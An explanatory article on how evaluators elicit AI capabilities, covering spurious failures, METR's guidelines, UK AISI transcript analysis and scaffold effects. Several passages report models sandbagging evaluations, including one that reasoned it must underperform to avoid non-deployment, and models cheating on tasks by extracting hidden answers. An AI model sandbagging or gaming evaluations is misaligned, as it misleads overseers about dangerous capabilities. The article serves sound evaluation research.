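# The order of methods for eliciting AI capabilities during evaluation

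## What elicitation is and why its order matters

Capability elicitation is the work evaluators do after an AI model's training to get the model to show what it can already do, or could do with modest further effort. A language model's score on a test depends on the wording of the prompt, the tools it can use, the number of attempts it gets and any extra training aimed at that kind of task. Two teams can therefore report quite different scores for the same model, and the order in which they made their improvements can be one reason.

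Developers use evaluation scores to judge, before release, whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and a score that is too low can lead them to release a dangerous model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, match what likely misusers could manage, and minimise under-elicitation (stopping with a score well below what the relevant users or attackers could obtain). Practice varies between developers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, compared eight of them in *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) and found descriptions of elicitation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

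### What a low score can mean

Suppose an evaluator asks a model to fix a bug in a small Python program. The model works as an agent, reading files, running commands and using the results to choose its next step, until it submits a fix. The fix then fails a set of hidden tests.

An agent may fail because the model cannot find the bug, or because something breaks in its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, manages its memory and lets it act in steps. The elicitation guidelines from METR (2024), a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, give the example of agent code that accidentally cuts off the task instructions. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) mentions agents that get stuck at a CAPTCHA, a rate limit or a fragile on-screen button. These are spurious failures, meaning that their cause is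 easy to fix and has little to do with capability.

Poor prompting is harder to spot. An agent with working tools and complete instructions may never run its program before submitting because the prompt doesn't mention that it can, and the transcript then looks like a lack of ability. An agent may also give up with most of its budget left. *Knowing is not enough; we must apply* scores how long an agent keeps trying separately from how well it uses each additional unit of budget. The required answer format can also hide an ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses false-belief tests, which check whether someone understands that another person can be mistaken. A model trained only to predict text may be unable to answer in the required format but still show the relevant ability in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

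Cognitive scientists would say that the test measured performance but missed competence, the underlying ability. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) argues that language model researchers use this distinction almost entirely to warn that a good score may not reflect real ability, and much less often to warn that a bad score may hide it.

The model may also be able to fix the bug but not do so. Sandbagging means performing below one's ability on an evaluation, either strategically or because of training to do so. The evidence for strategic sandbagging needs careful interpretation. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) points out that in the paper that coined the term for AI, the system prompt told the model to give wrong answers where a right one might provide dangerous information. In another experiment, which came closer to strategic sandbagging, researchers still supplied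 the motive by giving a model the goal of advancing mathematics and telling it that scoring above 50% would rule out its deployment. The model did worse and wrote in its reasoning that it had to underperform.

Research on countering sandbagging mostly relies on artificial versions of it. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes two established protocols. Researchers either prompt the model with both an incentive and an instruction to underperform, or train a password-locked model, which performs well only when its prompt contains a password. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes less dramatic causes of underperformance. A model may remain averse to harmful tasks even after training meant to remove refusals, or it may tend to imitate what a human would write when another approach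 would suit it better.

### Showing a capability and possessing one

The most important distinction for elicitation is between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) draw it informally in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, because they knew of no rigorous account. A model exhibits a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. It possesses the capability if it would exhibit it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. A reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but could not include a French–English dictionary. Similarly, it could remind the coding agent to run the program, but could not name the faulty line. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical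 version of the same idea, in which a system has a capability just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

Neither definition covers what a little training would add, which Greenblatt and colleagues leave out deliberately. An evaluator might therefore want any of three quantities: what the model does as tested, what it could do with a working setup and some reasonable prompt, and what it could do after modest further training. Given a hundred bugs like the one above, the agent might fix 30 as tested, 50 with the faults repaired and a sensible prompt, and 60 after some fine-tuning. These figures are invented, but they will be useful below.

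Which quantity to estimate depends on who will have access to the model. People who reach it only through a developer's interface can rewrite prompts, but they cannot change the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, unless the developer offers fine-tuning. For them the relevant figure is 50. If the weights are public or could be stolen, it is 60. METR aims for something close to the 60, a score that represents what is likely to be accessible "with plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". Another reason it gives for active elicitation is that a developer could adjust a model to fail the specific tasks in an evaluation while keeping most of the ability, which is harder to do when evaluators work to improve the score.

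The elicitation gap is the difference between an evaluation's measured score and the score that better elicitation would have reached. Nobody observes the second score. A success shows that the model can do the task, at least if it hasn't memorised the answer, but a failure doesn't show that it can't, because an untried setup might have worked. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that evaluations cannot set upper bounds on capability, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation is optimal. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, similarly told Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024) that METR had no great systematic way to be confident that nobody would find a technique that worked far better. She also said, more reassuringly, that the public found fewer such surprises after GPT-4's release than METR had expected.

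In a companion report, METR (2024) tried to measure how large these gaps can be by running a series of agents on 195 tasks. With the same simple scaffold, the raw pretrained GPT-4 succeeded on about 5% of tasks and the June 2023 version, after OpenAI's further training, on about 30%. METR's own improvements to tools and prompts, plus a trained model that chose among eight candidate actions at each step, raised this to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. The models are long obsolete, and the gain from OpenAI's further training is probably overstated because METR spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model. Still, that gain was about as large as the one from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, credits METR with showing that elicitation makes a much larger difference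 than the model version does, but these results show only that the two differences are comparable.

Evaluators close the gap by trying changes until the score goes up, but if they keep rewriting the prompt against the same hundred bugs, they will end up with a prompt that suits those bugs in particular. They can avoid this by tuning on a development set and taking the final score on a separate test set. This is why Barnes, in her conversation with Filan, described an evaluation as a protocol and a benchmark as usually just a dataset. Under such a protocol, the evaluator removes the spurious failures on the development set, then runs the test set and watches for signs of a bad measurement.

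### The methods, their cost and the access they need

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) divides the compute an improvement needs into one-time compute for any fine-tuning, measured as a share of the original training compute, and compute for running the model, measured as a multiple of what it used before. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) divides access into three levels. Black-box access lets an evaluator query the model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access is full access, including the ability to fine-tune.

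The table's compute figures come from Davidson and colleagues, the amounts of training data from Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, and the 400 questions from the study of attention-head interventions.

| Method | What the evaluator changes | Typical cost | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs | Broken tools, truncated prompts, wrong scoring, refusals | Staff time to read transcripts | Black-box; a version of the model without refusals helps |
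| Prompts | Instructions, worked examples, requests to reason step by step | No training; 5 to 50 times the running cost for a few worked examples, about 10 times for step-by-step reasoning | Black-box |
| Tools and scaffolds | Command line, browser, memory, the loop in which the agent acts | Engineering time; about 80 times the running cost for one elaborate agent | Black-box |
| Extra run-time computing | Number of attempts, length of reasoning, a verifier that picks the best answer | About 200 times the running cost for a verifier that rates 100 candidates | Black-box |
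| Edits to activations | The numbers that pass through the network as it runs | Labelled examples to find and tune the edit (400 questions in one study) | White-box |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The weights, using examples of good answers (demonstrations) | From one demonstration to a few hundred; computing typically under 1% of the original training | White-box, or a fine-tuning service |
| Reinforcement learning | The weights, by making the model's own high-scoring attempts more likely | A reliable way to score answers; 32,000 scored attempts in one setup | White-box, or a service that accepts custom scoring |

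The multiples are useful for ranking the methods but for little else. Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's published results, mostly on models that reasoned at length only when told to, whereas many models now do so by default. The multiples also leave out human labour, which is often the larger cost. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could complete its procedure in a month. Long tasks are expensive even without tuning. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost of a single run in which an agent built and published an iPhone app at about $1,000, and the cost of Anthropic's experiment in having agents write a C compiler at about $20,000.

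Editing a model's activations can elicit hidden capabilities, but it is hard to place in this list. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) moved one internal coordinate of the model towards its value under honest behaviour. Across eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the difference between sandbagged and honest scores. Simpler edits, which just add a fixed vector to the activations, often failed. But as *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) acknowledges, anyone who can edit activations already has the weights, and can therefore elicit hidden capability with supervised fine-tuning. For most evaluators, the edits are a substitute for fine-tuning or a check on it, rather than an easier step to try first.

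It is also harder to tell whether methods further down the table reveal an ability or teach one. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues that reinforcement learning reveals abilities, because a few thousand maths problems can take a model further than millions of supervised examples did. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't settle whether the coding agent "could" fix those last ten bugs before anyone trained it. The definition of elicitation therefore has to rely partly on the word "modest" to separate revealing an ability from teaching one.

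### Three effects of order

The usual advice runs from least to most effort, starting with repairing faulty runs, then working on prompts, tools and extra attempts, and training the model last. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, summarises the institute's similar checklist as fixing egregious failures, making sure the model uses its tools properly and exhausting the prompt techniques that might help. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a set of recommendations to AI companies, recommends tools, many attempts and reading transcripts to fix spurious failures, and lists further training on similar tasks as a "bonus". *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) goes further and recommends fine-tuning on correct examples whenever possible. All of this reads more like a list of things to cover than a sequence.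 METR does set out a sequence, but puts basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools before sorting and fixing failures. It calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

Order can change the final score because each stage starts from the result of the previous one. For example, the agent whose scaffold cuts off the instructions never sees the whole task, so it will produce hardly any successful attempts for reinforcement learning to make more likely. Supervised fine-tuning in the same broken setup might raise the score, but partly by teaching the model to cope with a fault that one line of code would have fixed. In other cases, training may need to come first. A model that has never learned to act as an agent will fail in ways that better tools barely help with, and METR concluded from its GPT-4 results that basic fine-tuning should come before the evaluation.

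Order also determines what the evaluator still has the resources to do. Time spent on a twentieth prompt variant is not available for a training run, and an evaluator who discovers a broken scoring script after training may have to repeat the run. Resources are tight for external evaluators. Charnock and colleagues note that the evaluation groups Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that external testers cannot always train the model.

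Even when the final score is the same, the order of methods changes how much of the improvement is attributed to each. In the hundred-bug example, suppose that 20 of the agent's failures come from tool commands in a format the scaffold rejects, and that either a more forgiving scaffold or fine-tuning would fix them. An evaluator who fixes the scaffold first sees the score rise from 30 to 50, then to 60 with fine-tuning, and reports that fine-tuning added 10. An evaluator who fine-tunes first sees the score rise from 30 to 60, finds that fixing the scaffold then adds nothing, and reports that fine-tuning added 30. The second report would mislead someone deciding whether to offer the model through an interface without fine-tuning, because it suggests that users who can't fine-tune the model are limited to 30 when they could reach 50 with a better scaffold.

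## Finding and fixing failures that say little about capability

METR's elicitation guidelines, published in March 2024, are unusually explicit about how to handle failed runs. After some basic elicitation, the evaluator reads the runs that still fail and judges whether a little more work would fix each one. The evaluator then corrects the failures that look easy to fix, even on the test set, and counts the rest as failures. This way, the score can reflect a moderate elicitation effort without the evaluator having to do all of it.

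### Basic elicitation

METR's procedure begins with basic fine-tuning, so it doesn't strictly follow the order of repair, prompting, then training. The fine-tuning covers instruction following, tool use and "general agency", which is roughly the ability to pursue a goal over many steps. A model without general agency is likely to fail nearly every task in the same way, for instance by describing what it would do instead of doing it, and the transcripts then show little else.

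The evaluator also gives the model the best tools and scaffold available. The agent must at least be able to reason step by step, use a command line and see the output, and manage tasks too long for its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). METR supplied some baseline agents but expected developers to have much better ones. If there are several versions of the model or the scaffold, the evaluator either runs them all and keeps the best one, or runs a few and explains why those should do best.

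This stage is complete when the model reliably follows instructions, uses the right format for its tools, tries to use them appropriately and makes a reasonable attempt at the goal. It shouldn't be noticeably worse at any of these than models of the previous generation. Developers now usually do this training before they release a model as an agent, so many evaluators mostly need to check the model rather than train it. If the model fails the check and an outside evaluator can't fine-tune it, they can try to compensate with prompts or ask the developer for a better version.

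### Three classes of failure

Once the basics are in place, the evaluator reads the failed runs and sorts them into three classes.

| Class | METR's criteria | Examples | On the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious failure | Unrelated to underlying ability; a bug fix, a little training data or some work on the scaffold removes it; the same fix works on nearly all other tasks | The agent's code cuts off the instructions; the model refuses on ethical grounds; it submits an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left | The evaluator corrects it |
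| Real failure | No obvious fix; unclear whether the model could easily learn the skill | The model misunderstands a tricky technical concept, or struggles to use information from earlier in the run | It stands, after a good-faith attempt to fix such failures on the development set |
| Tradeoff | An easy fix exists for this task but may cause problems on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | The evaluator either corrects it like a spurious failure, or works on it on the development set and lets the remaining cases stand |

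Bugs always count as spurious, wherever they occur. The scoring script may be wrong, a library the task needs may have gone offline, or a rate limit may stall the agent during a time-sensitive step. METR also includes cases where the instructions are ambiguous and the agent scores badly after following a reasonable interpretation. It also includes tasks that are harder for the agent because it lacks useful information that the people who first attempted them had.

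A failure caused by missing knowledge can be spurious or real. It is spurious if the model doesn't know today's date or how its scaffold works, because the evaluator can fix this by adding a few lines to every prompt. If the model lacks a key fact about one particular task, the failure is real, because no general text would have supplied that fact.

The hardest cases concern what METR calls dispositions, the model's habits and assumptions. Examples include waiting for a confirmation that will never come, or doing half of a task and suggesting that someone else finish it. METR gives three tests for calling such a failure spurious: an attentive person without specialist knowledge could notice and correct it, GPT-4 could learn to identify it with high accuracy, and it recurs mostly in the same direction. To illustrate the third test, a model that always assumes tasks are easier than they are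 has a bias that an instruction or some training could probably correct. A model that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how much budget an approach will take has poor judgement, which METR counts as a real failure.

Some failures are hard to classify. Giving up on a task with plenty of budget left is a spurious failure, but giving up too easily on one approach is a tradeoff, since an agent told to persist may spend its whole budget on an approach that can't work. When a browsing tool garbles one web page, METR tells evaluators to treat this as underperformance by the agent, not as a bug, if the fix would be special code for that page. Otherwise, an evaluator could write such code for every page in the test and end up with an agent that works nowhere else.

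METR based these classes and criteria on its experience of which failures had been easy to fix. It had not yet run a full evaluation by this method, or tested whether the classes are natural clusters and whether the failures in them respond to fixes as expected. The criteria are still useful for deciding where to look, but calling a failure "spurious" is a prediction about what a fix would do, and testing that prediction requires applying the fix and running the task again.

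### From the development set to the test set

The evaluator identifies the most important causes of failure on the development set and works on them with whatever method suits. They fix spurious failures. For tradeoffs and real failures, they train the model further or improve the scaffold, while trying not to tailor either to the development tasks. Training therefore appears both at the start of METR's procedure and inside this loop. METR organises the work much more by type of failure than by type of method.

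The loop ends when the evaluator has addressed all the spurious failures and every other major type of failure. If new types keep emerging, the evaluator can instead stop after addressing the five biggest causes. This limits the work but sometimes leaves fixable failures.

The evaluator can also decide at this stage to "patch over" a type of failure, which means correcting it by hand whenever it appears, including on the test set. Patching suits failures that are easy to recognise but tedious to remove. It helps that the evaluator decides this before the test, without knowing how much patching will change the score.

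On the test set, the evaluator again identifies every failure. If a failure is spurious or of a type already chosen for patching, METR allows the evaluator to fix the problem and rerun the task, patch the problem and let the agent continue from that point, or count the run as a success. The evaluator counts all other failures as failures.

METR suggests that a third party then review the transcripts. The reviewer checks that every run counted as a failure has an explanation of what went wrong, and that the evaluator was allowed to leave the failure unfixed. The evaluator may leave a real failure that they tried and failed to remove on the development set, a tradeoff whose fix didn't carry over to the test set, or a non-spurious failure that never appeared on the development set. This last exception makes the choice of development tasks quite important, because many fixable failures will pass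 review if the development set is little like the test set.

### One set of runs, three scores

The three treatments can produce very different scores. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs, each on a different task, and succeeds in 30. The evaluator reads the 70 failures and classes 28 as spurious and 42 as real failures or tradeoffs. (These figures are invented and separate from the earlier example of a hundred bugs.)

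If the evaluator leaves the 28 spurious failures as they are, the score is 30. If the evaluator fixes the faults and reruns those tasks, and half succeed, the score is 30 + 14 = 44. Counting all 28 as successes gives 58. The model, the tasks and the classification are the same in each case.

Rerunning gives the best estimate when the evaluator has the resources for it, because an agent with working tools will still sometimes fail for a real reason that was not visible before the repair. The repair must only remove the fault, and each task should get a single rerun. If the evaluator gave each of the 28 tasks up to two reruns, and the agent had a 50% chance of success each time, about 21 would succeed instead of 14 and the score would be 51. The extra 7 points would come from the extra attempts, which other methods also use to raise scores, and not from the repair.

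On long tasks, letting the agent continue from the point of the fault takes less time and compute than restarting. This makes sense for an isolated fault, such as a connection that dropped after six hours of otherwise normal work. But whoever patches the fault has just read what the agent was doing and can easily hint at what it should do next.

Counting a failed run as a success is right when the agent finished the work and the scoring was at fault. Counting all of these runs as successes is too generous, because it assumes that the agent would never have failed for another reason, but it can still save work. If the developer would only become concerned at a score of 65, then 58 is low enough that the evaluator can skip the reruns. If the level of concern is 50, the evaluator has to do them, because 44 is below that level and 58 is above it. Either way, 58 is not an upper bound on the model's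 capability, since better prompts or training might fix some of the other 42 failures.

A score that includes the failures isn't a good estimate of capability, but leaving them in is defensible when the question is about the setup itself, such as how a product behaves for users who can't remove its refusals. It is also defensible when the evaluator has lost access to the model, provided the report states how many failures looked spurious and presents 30 as a floor.

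Dropping runs that hit faults, which METR doesn't list as a treatment but many evaluators will want to do, can make the score too high. It assumes that faults are equally common on easy and hard tasks. Long tasks give a connection more time to fail and also tend to be hard, so the remaining runs may be on easier tasks than the original set. In this example, dropping the 28 runs and dividing 30 by the remaining 72 gives 42%, close to the 44% from rerunning, but only because of the figures chosen.

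### Reading transcripts at scale

All of these treatments require someone to read the failures first. METR asks evaluators to read every test-set run that scored below the maximum and describe why the agent fell short. It lists this labour as a weakness of the method. A small team can read 70 transcripts, but a modern evaluation can produce thousands.

In October 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published the findings of a more systematic reading in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. The institute had run nine models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, hacking exercises in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text called a flag. Each model attempted each task ten times, which produced 6,390 transcripts, many over 10,000 words long. Two developers, anonymised as A and B, had released the models between February 2024 and May 2025.

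The team first read failed runs from ten of the tasks to decide what to measure across the whole set. Simple counts then showed that about 30% of the transcripts from a model labelled B4 were roughly 800 messages long. In those transcripts, 95% of the model's messages were refusals, which it typically entered through the tool for submitting flags. B4 used that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. These long runs all counted as failures in the pass rate, although the model hadn't tried to solve the hacking tasks.

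Other models gave up less obviously. A1, B2 and B3 would work on a task for a while, then declare it impossible, ask the user for help, or summarise their progress and stop. Their messages tended to get longer as they did so, and they made fewer tool calls. The scaffold required a tool call in every turn, but B1, B2 and B3 made one in fewer than 75% of their messages. Two agents were below 50%, according to *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, AISI's shorter summary of the study. After each message without a tool call, the scaffold inserted a prompt to continue, which used up budget and cluttered the model's context. Token counts also showed that two of developer A's reasoning models hardly used their reasoning mode, although the team had set it to "high".

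Many of these failures look spurious by METR's criteria, because they recur, go in one direction, and can be recognised without any knowledge of hacking. However, AISI did not fix the faults and rerun the tasks, so it could say only that B4's pass rate might have been much higher. In the example above, this would be like finding the 28 spurious failures without learning that 14 of them would have been successes.

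The team also gave GPT-4.1 one message at a time and asked whether it contained a particular statement, such as that the task couldn't be solved with the information provided. This was more reliable than scanning whole transcripts at once. Checking ten failed runs from each of the nine models cost about £300, which is manageable for a sample but adds up over thousands of transcripts. On unsolved tasks, B1, B2 and B3 made statements of this kind, or told the user what to do, in 20% to 60% of their messages.

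The same scan found almost no problems in B5, developer B's newest model. But a keyword search had found a standard refusal phrase in 10% of B5's transcripts and a warning about the developer's usage policy in 31%. These results are compatible because the scan measured the share of messages on a small selection of tasks, while the search counted transcripts in which the phrase appeared at least once. Still, an evaluator who relied on the scan alone would have missed a fault in nearly a third of B5's runs. AISI therefore recommends checking results by several methods and reporting the outcomes alongside the scores.

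Evaluators have since started to standardise this work. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its evaluations for cheating, it found it infeasible to review every transcript by hand, so it built a system of AI reviewers. Researchers from AISI, CAISI, METR and other groups then pooled their methods. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) recommends reading a sample of runs before automating anything. Its suggestions for what to sample include runs that hit a token limit or a tool error, tasks where the score varied a lot between attempts, and cases where the model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones.

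Their worked example follows a refusal problem from discovery to measurement. A model had done unexpectedly badly on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and a look at the low-scoring runs showed that it sometimes declined key steps as "too dangerous". A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few cases but missed others, because models refuse in many different ways. The researchers therefore wrote a prompt for a language model that sorted whole transcripts into four categories, from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal. On 400 transcripts that a researcher had labelled, its F1 score for telling refusals from non-refusals was 0.998. (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found, and 1 is perfect.)

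That figure probably overstates how well the method works. Refusals are relatively easy to recognise, one researcher supplied the labels, and the team refined a definition after looking at the validation results, then checked the new version against the same set. That last step repeats the problem of tuning on the test set, this time with the scanner. Dubois and colleagues also report that such scanners sometimes start doing the task in the transcript instead of grading it, report content that isn't there, or lose track of details in the middle of a long text. Asking the scanner to cite the relevant lines makes false reports easier to catch, but a person still has to read some of the transcripts it didn't flag to find what it missed.

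For capability evaluations, the paper also advises fixing problems in the environment before analysing the model's behaviour, because missing tools or unclear instructions can confound the measurement. An evaluator who starts with the prompt may end up writing one that compensates for a missing tool.

Software for this work is becoming more common. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)* introduced a tool for identifying corrupted tasks and fixing scaffold problems. AISI helped build Inspect Scout, which Dubois and colleagues use in their examples. It has since released Transect, which helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

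### How METR handles such failures now

METR treats spurious failures differently in its recent model reports than in its 2024 guidelines. The reports' main result is a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. In November 2025, METR used 170 tasks to estimate a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

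Researchers at METR had read many of the failed runs of an earlier version of the model, and some of the failures seemed spurious because the tasks had ambiguous instructions or assumed tools that the agent lacked. METR identified seven problematic tasks and recalculated the horizon without them, which raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. It kept the lower figure as its main estimate. The difference was small compared with the confidence interval, which ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and it didn't affect METR's conclusions about risk. GPT-5's horizon also rose by about 28% without the seven tasks, so the comparison between the two models didn't change either.

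Under the 2024 guidelines, METR would have corrected these failures in the score itself. The 2025 report instead leaves them in and states how much they matter. METR gave a good reason for caution, calling its own correction "a highly biased procedure" because it had investigated only failed runs. Looking for broken tasks only among failures can only raise the score, because tasks broken in the model's favour stay in.

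However, METR did correct its main estimate for cheating. A monitor based on GPT-5 flagged 27 of 385 runs, and people confirmed 14 of those as cheating. METR counted the 14 as failures, which lowered the horizon by about an hour. Both decisions lower the main estimate. Reversing both would raise the horizon to about 5 hours 15 minutes, nearly twice as long. METR also reported this figure and thought it was still far from concerning, but for a model closer to a dangerous level, the higher figure would matter more.

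Broken tasks also matter more as models improve, because they make up a larger share of the remaining failures once a model has solved most of the sound tasks. METR calculated a horizon for an imaginary agent that matched the best real agent on each task. Removing the seven tasks raised this horizon from about 10 hours to 15 hours 35 minutes. The imaginary agent benefits from every lucky run, so neither figure describes a real system, but the larger effect suggests that an evaluator who could safely ignore a few faulty tasks in 2025 may not be able to do so with a stronger model.

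METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, its standard practice, and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Spurious successes raise problems of their own, but the choice of how to count them resembles the one in the 100-run example. A run in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly, so counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, and counting it as a success may overstate it. The evaluator would learn more by closing the loophole and running the task again. Changing the instructions might also help, since METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks influences how often models cheat.

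A fault can also come from the developer. METR received a version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 7 November 2025 and learned on 11 November that it should treat this version as final. The next day, it learned that a bug might have affected this version and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November, and it obtained the main results in the published report after the warning. If METR had spent the first five days fine-tuning the model, it might have had to repeat that work too.

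### When the classification is wrong

Among the method's weaknesses, METR expected that the score would be too low if evaluators treated a fixable failure as real, and might be too high if they treated a real failure as spurious. The score will also be too low if a limitation that more work could easily remove never shows up as a specific failure. For example, a model might be slightly less careful than it could be throughout a run without making any single mistake that a reader would notice.

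It can be hard to judge whether a failure reflects a model's capability. After many attempts at one task, AISI's model A1 wrote that it could not continue because it lacked access to the necessary program files. If the files were missing, the task had a bug. If they were there and the model had hardly looked, this was a spurious failure of disposition. If the model had searched properly and failed to find them, the failure may have been real. The message reads the same in all three cases, so the evaluator has to check the environment as well as the transcript, which a scanner that reads one message at a time can't do.

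The 100-run example shows the effect of each error. Suppose first that 10 of the 42 failures classed as real or as tradeoffs were spurious, and that half of them would have succeeded after a repair. The score should then have been 49 instead of 44. Evaluators won't find the missing 5 points later in the procedure unless somebody reads those runs again.

Now suppose the mistake went the other way, and 8 of the 28 supposedly spurious failures were real. The correct score is 40, which is the original 30 successes plus half of the 20 runs that the repair could help. Rerunning all 28 might give 42, if the model happens to succeed on 2 of the 8 tasks on the second try. Counting all 28 as successes would still give 58. Rerunning therefore limits the error from calling too many failures spurious, so the evaluator can apply the label fairly liberally as long as every run labeled spurious is repeated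 in the repaired setup.

METR's third-party review is lopsided in a similar way. The reviewer checks whether each run the evaluator counted as a failure should remain one, which helps catch scores that are too low. That fits the purpose of a safety evaluation, where missing a dangerous capability is usually the worse mistake and a developer who wants to release a model has a reason to call failures real. But the review does much less to catch an evaluator who counts doubtful runs as successes. When a result depends on doubtful runs, the evaluator should publish the score under each way of counting them, along with the number of runs in each class, so readers can see how much of the result depends on judgement.

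## Prompts, tools and extra computing at run time

After fixing the faults, an evaluator can still raise a score without changing the model's weights. Evaluators and most of the model's users can reword the prompt, provide better tools, rebuild the scaffold, or let the agent run longer and make more attempts.

The gains from these methods are hard to compare because researchers measured them on different tests. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a better prompt raises a model's score on a test from 40% to 50%, and the model would have needed five times as much training compute to reach 50% with the old prompt, the gain is 5. Most of the methods they examined had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. For example, Toolformer, a small model that had learned to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on factual and mathematical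 questions. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was at least 20.

The unit can make a narrow improvement look very large. Combining cleaner training data with a majority vote over many answers produced a gain above 2,000 on two maths benchmarks, but on two broader science benchmarks the gain was only shown to exceed 6. Many of the figures are only lower bounds. UK AISI still quoted a range of five to twenty times in 2025 to explain why elicitation matters, but recent studies mostly measure the gain directly, in percentage points or in the length of task a model can complete.

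### Instructions, examples and reasoning

Clearer instructions take very little effort to try, so it makes sense to try them first. They help when the model has misread the task or answered in the wrong form. The coding agent from earlier might fix the right bug but also rename a function that the hidden tests call, and one sentence telling it not to rename functions would prevent this. Rewording can't supply knowledge or skill that the model lacks, and it doesn't always bring out an ability that the model is holding back, as UK AISI found in its auditing game.

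Worked examples show the model what a good answer looks like, and it tends to continue the pattern. This is useful when the required format or level of detail is hard to describe. Davidson and colleagues estimate the gain at more than 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and lower on other tests. The examples have to differ enough from the test tasks that the model can't copy the solution.

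Asking a language model to reason step by step gives it more computation, because it does a roughly fixed amount for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. It also lets the model build on earlier results. Davidson and colleagues found a gain above 9 on many benchmarks. With models that reason by default, the evaluator's main decision is how high to set the reasoning effort. A higher setting can reveal an ability that needs several steps, but it won't help much with a fact the model never learned.

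*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the EU, recommends choosing the effort setting to suit the purpose of the evaluation and reporting it with the score. Higher effort generally helps, especially in advanced mathematics, but costs more. The guidance also warns that different companies may serve the same model with different context lengths or at lower numerical precision. An evaluator can catch this early by running a few tasks and comparing the results with published scores, rather than risk spending days improving prompts for a degraded copy of the model.

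### Tools and scaffolds

An evaluation that gives a model tools measures the model and the tools together. This is usually the right thing to measure when judging risk, because attackers also have search engines and command lines. It is a weaker measure of what the model knows, and an agent with internet access may find the benchmark's answers online. Evaluators should provide the tools a task obviously needs before they work on the wording of prompts, because rewording a prompt cannot make up for a missing tool, such as a browser.

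The scaffold determines how the agent uses its tools. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require a general assistant to browse, read files and reason in several steps. He registered his predictions in advance and tested five models on 53 easier and 86 harder questions, with three attempts at each. The baseline was ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and acting. In the second scaffold, the model acted as a planner, an actor and a rater who reviewed progress. In the third, the model wrote a plan without using tools, then carried it out under a fresh prompt.

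Claude Opus 4.7 showed the largest difference, scoring 56% on the harder questions with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. This held for the three Anthropic models on the easier questions, where the difference between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, the weakest, and 3 for Opus. But on the harder questions, the difference was 26 points for Haiku and 28 for Opus.

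However, the 28 points don't measure the effect of the scaffold alone. The baseline had a web browser instead of the search tool that the other two had, and it lacked a text editor. The study also had the kind of fault that the previous section recommends fixing first. Anthropic's servers returned an error code that its software library couldn't read, which mostly affected the two more structured scaffolds. The difference for Opus was 14 points when Starace counted the affected runs as failures and 28 when he dropped them. Dropping runs can leave an easier set of questions for the scaffolds that lost the most runs, so the true difference could lie between the two figures. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, so the planning steps may have substituted for reasoning.

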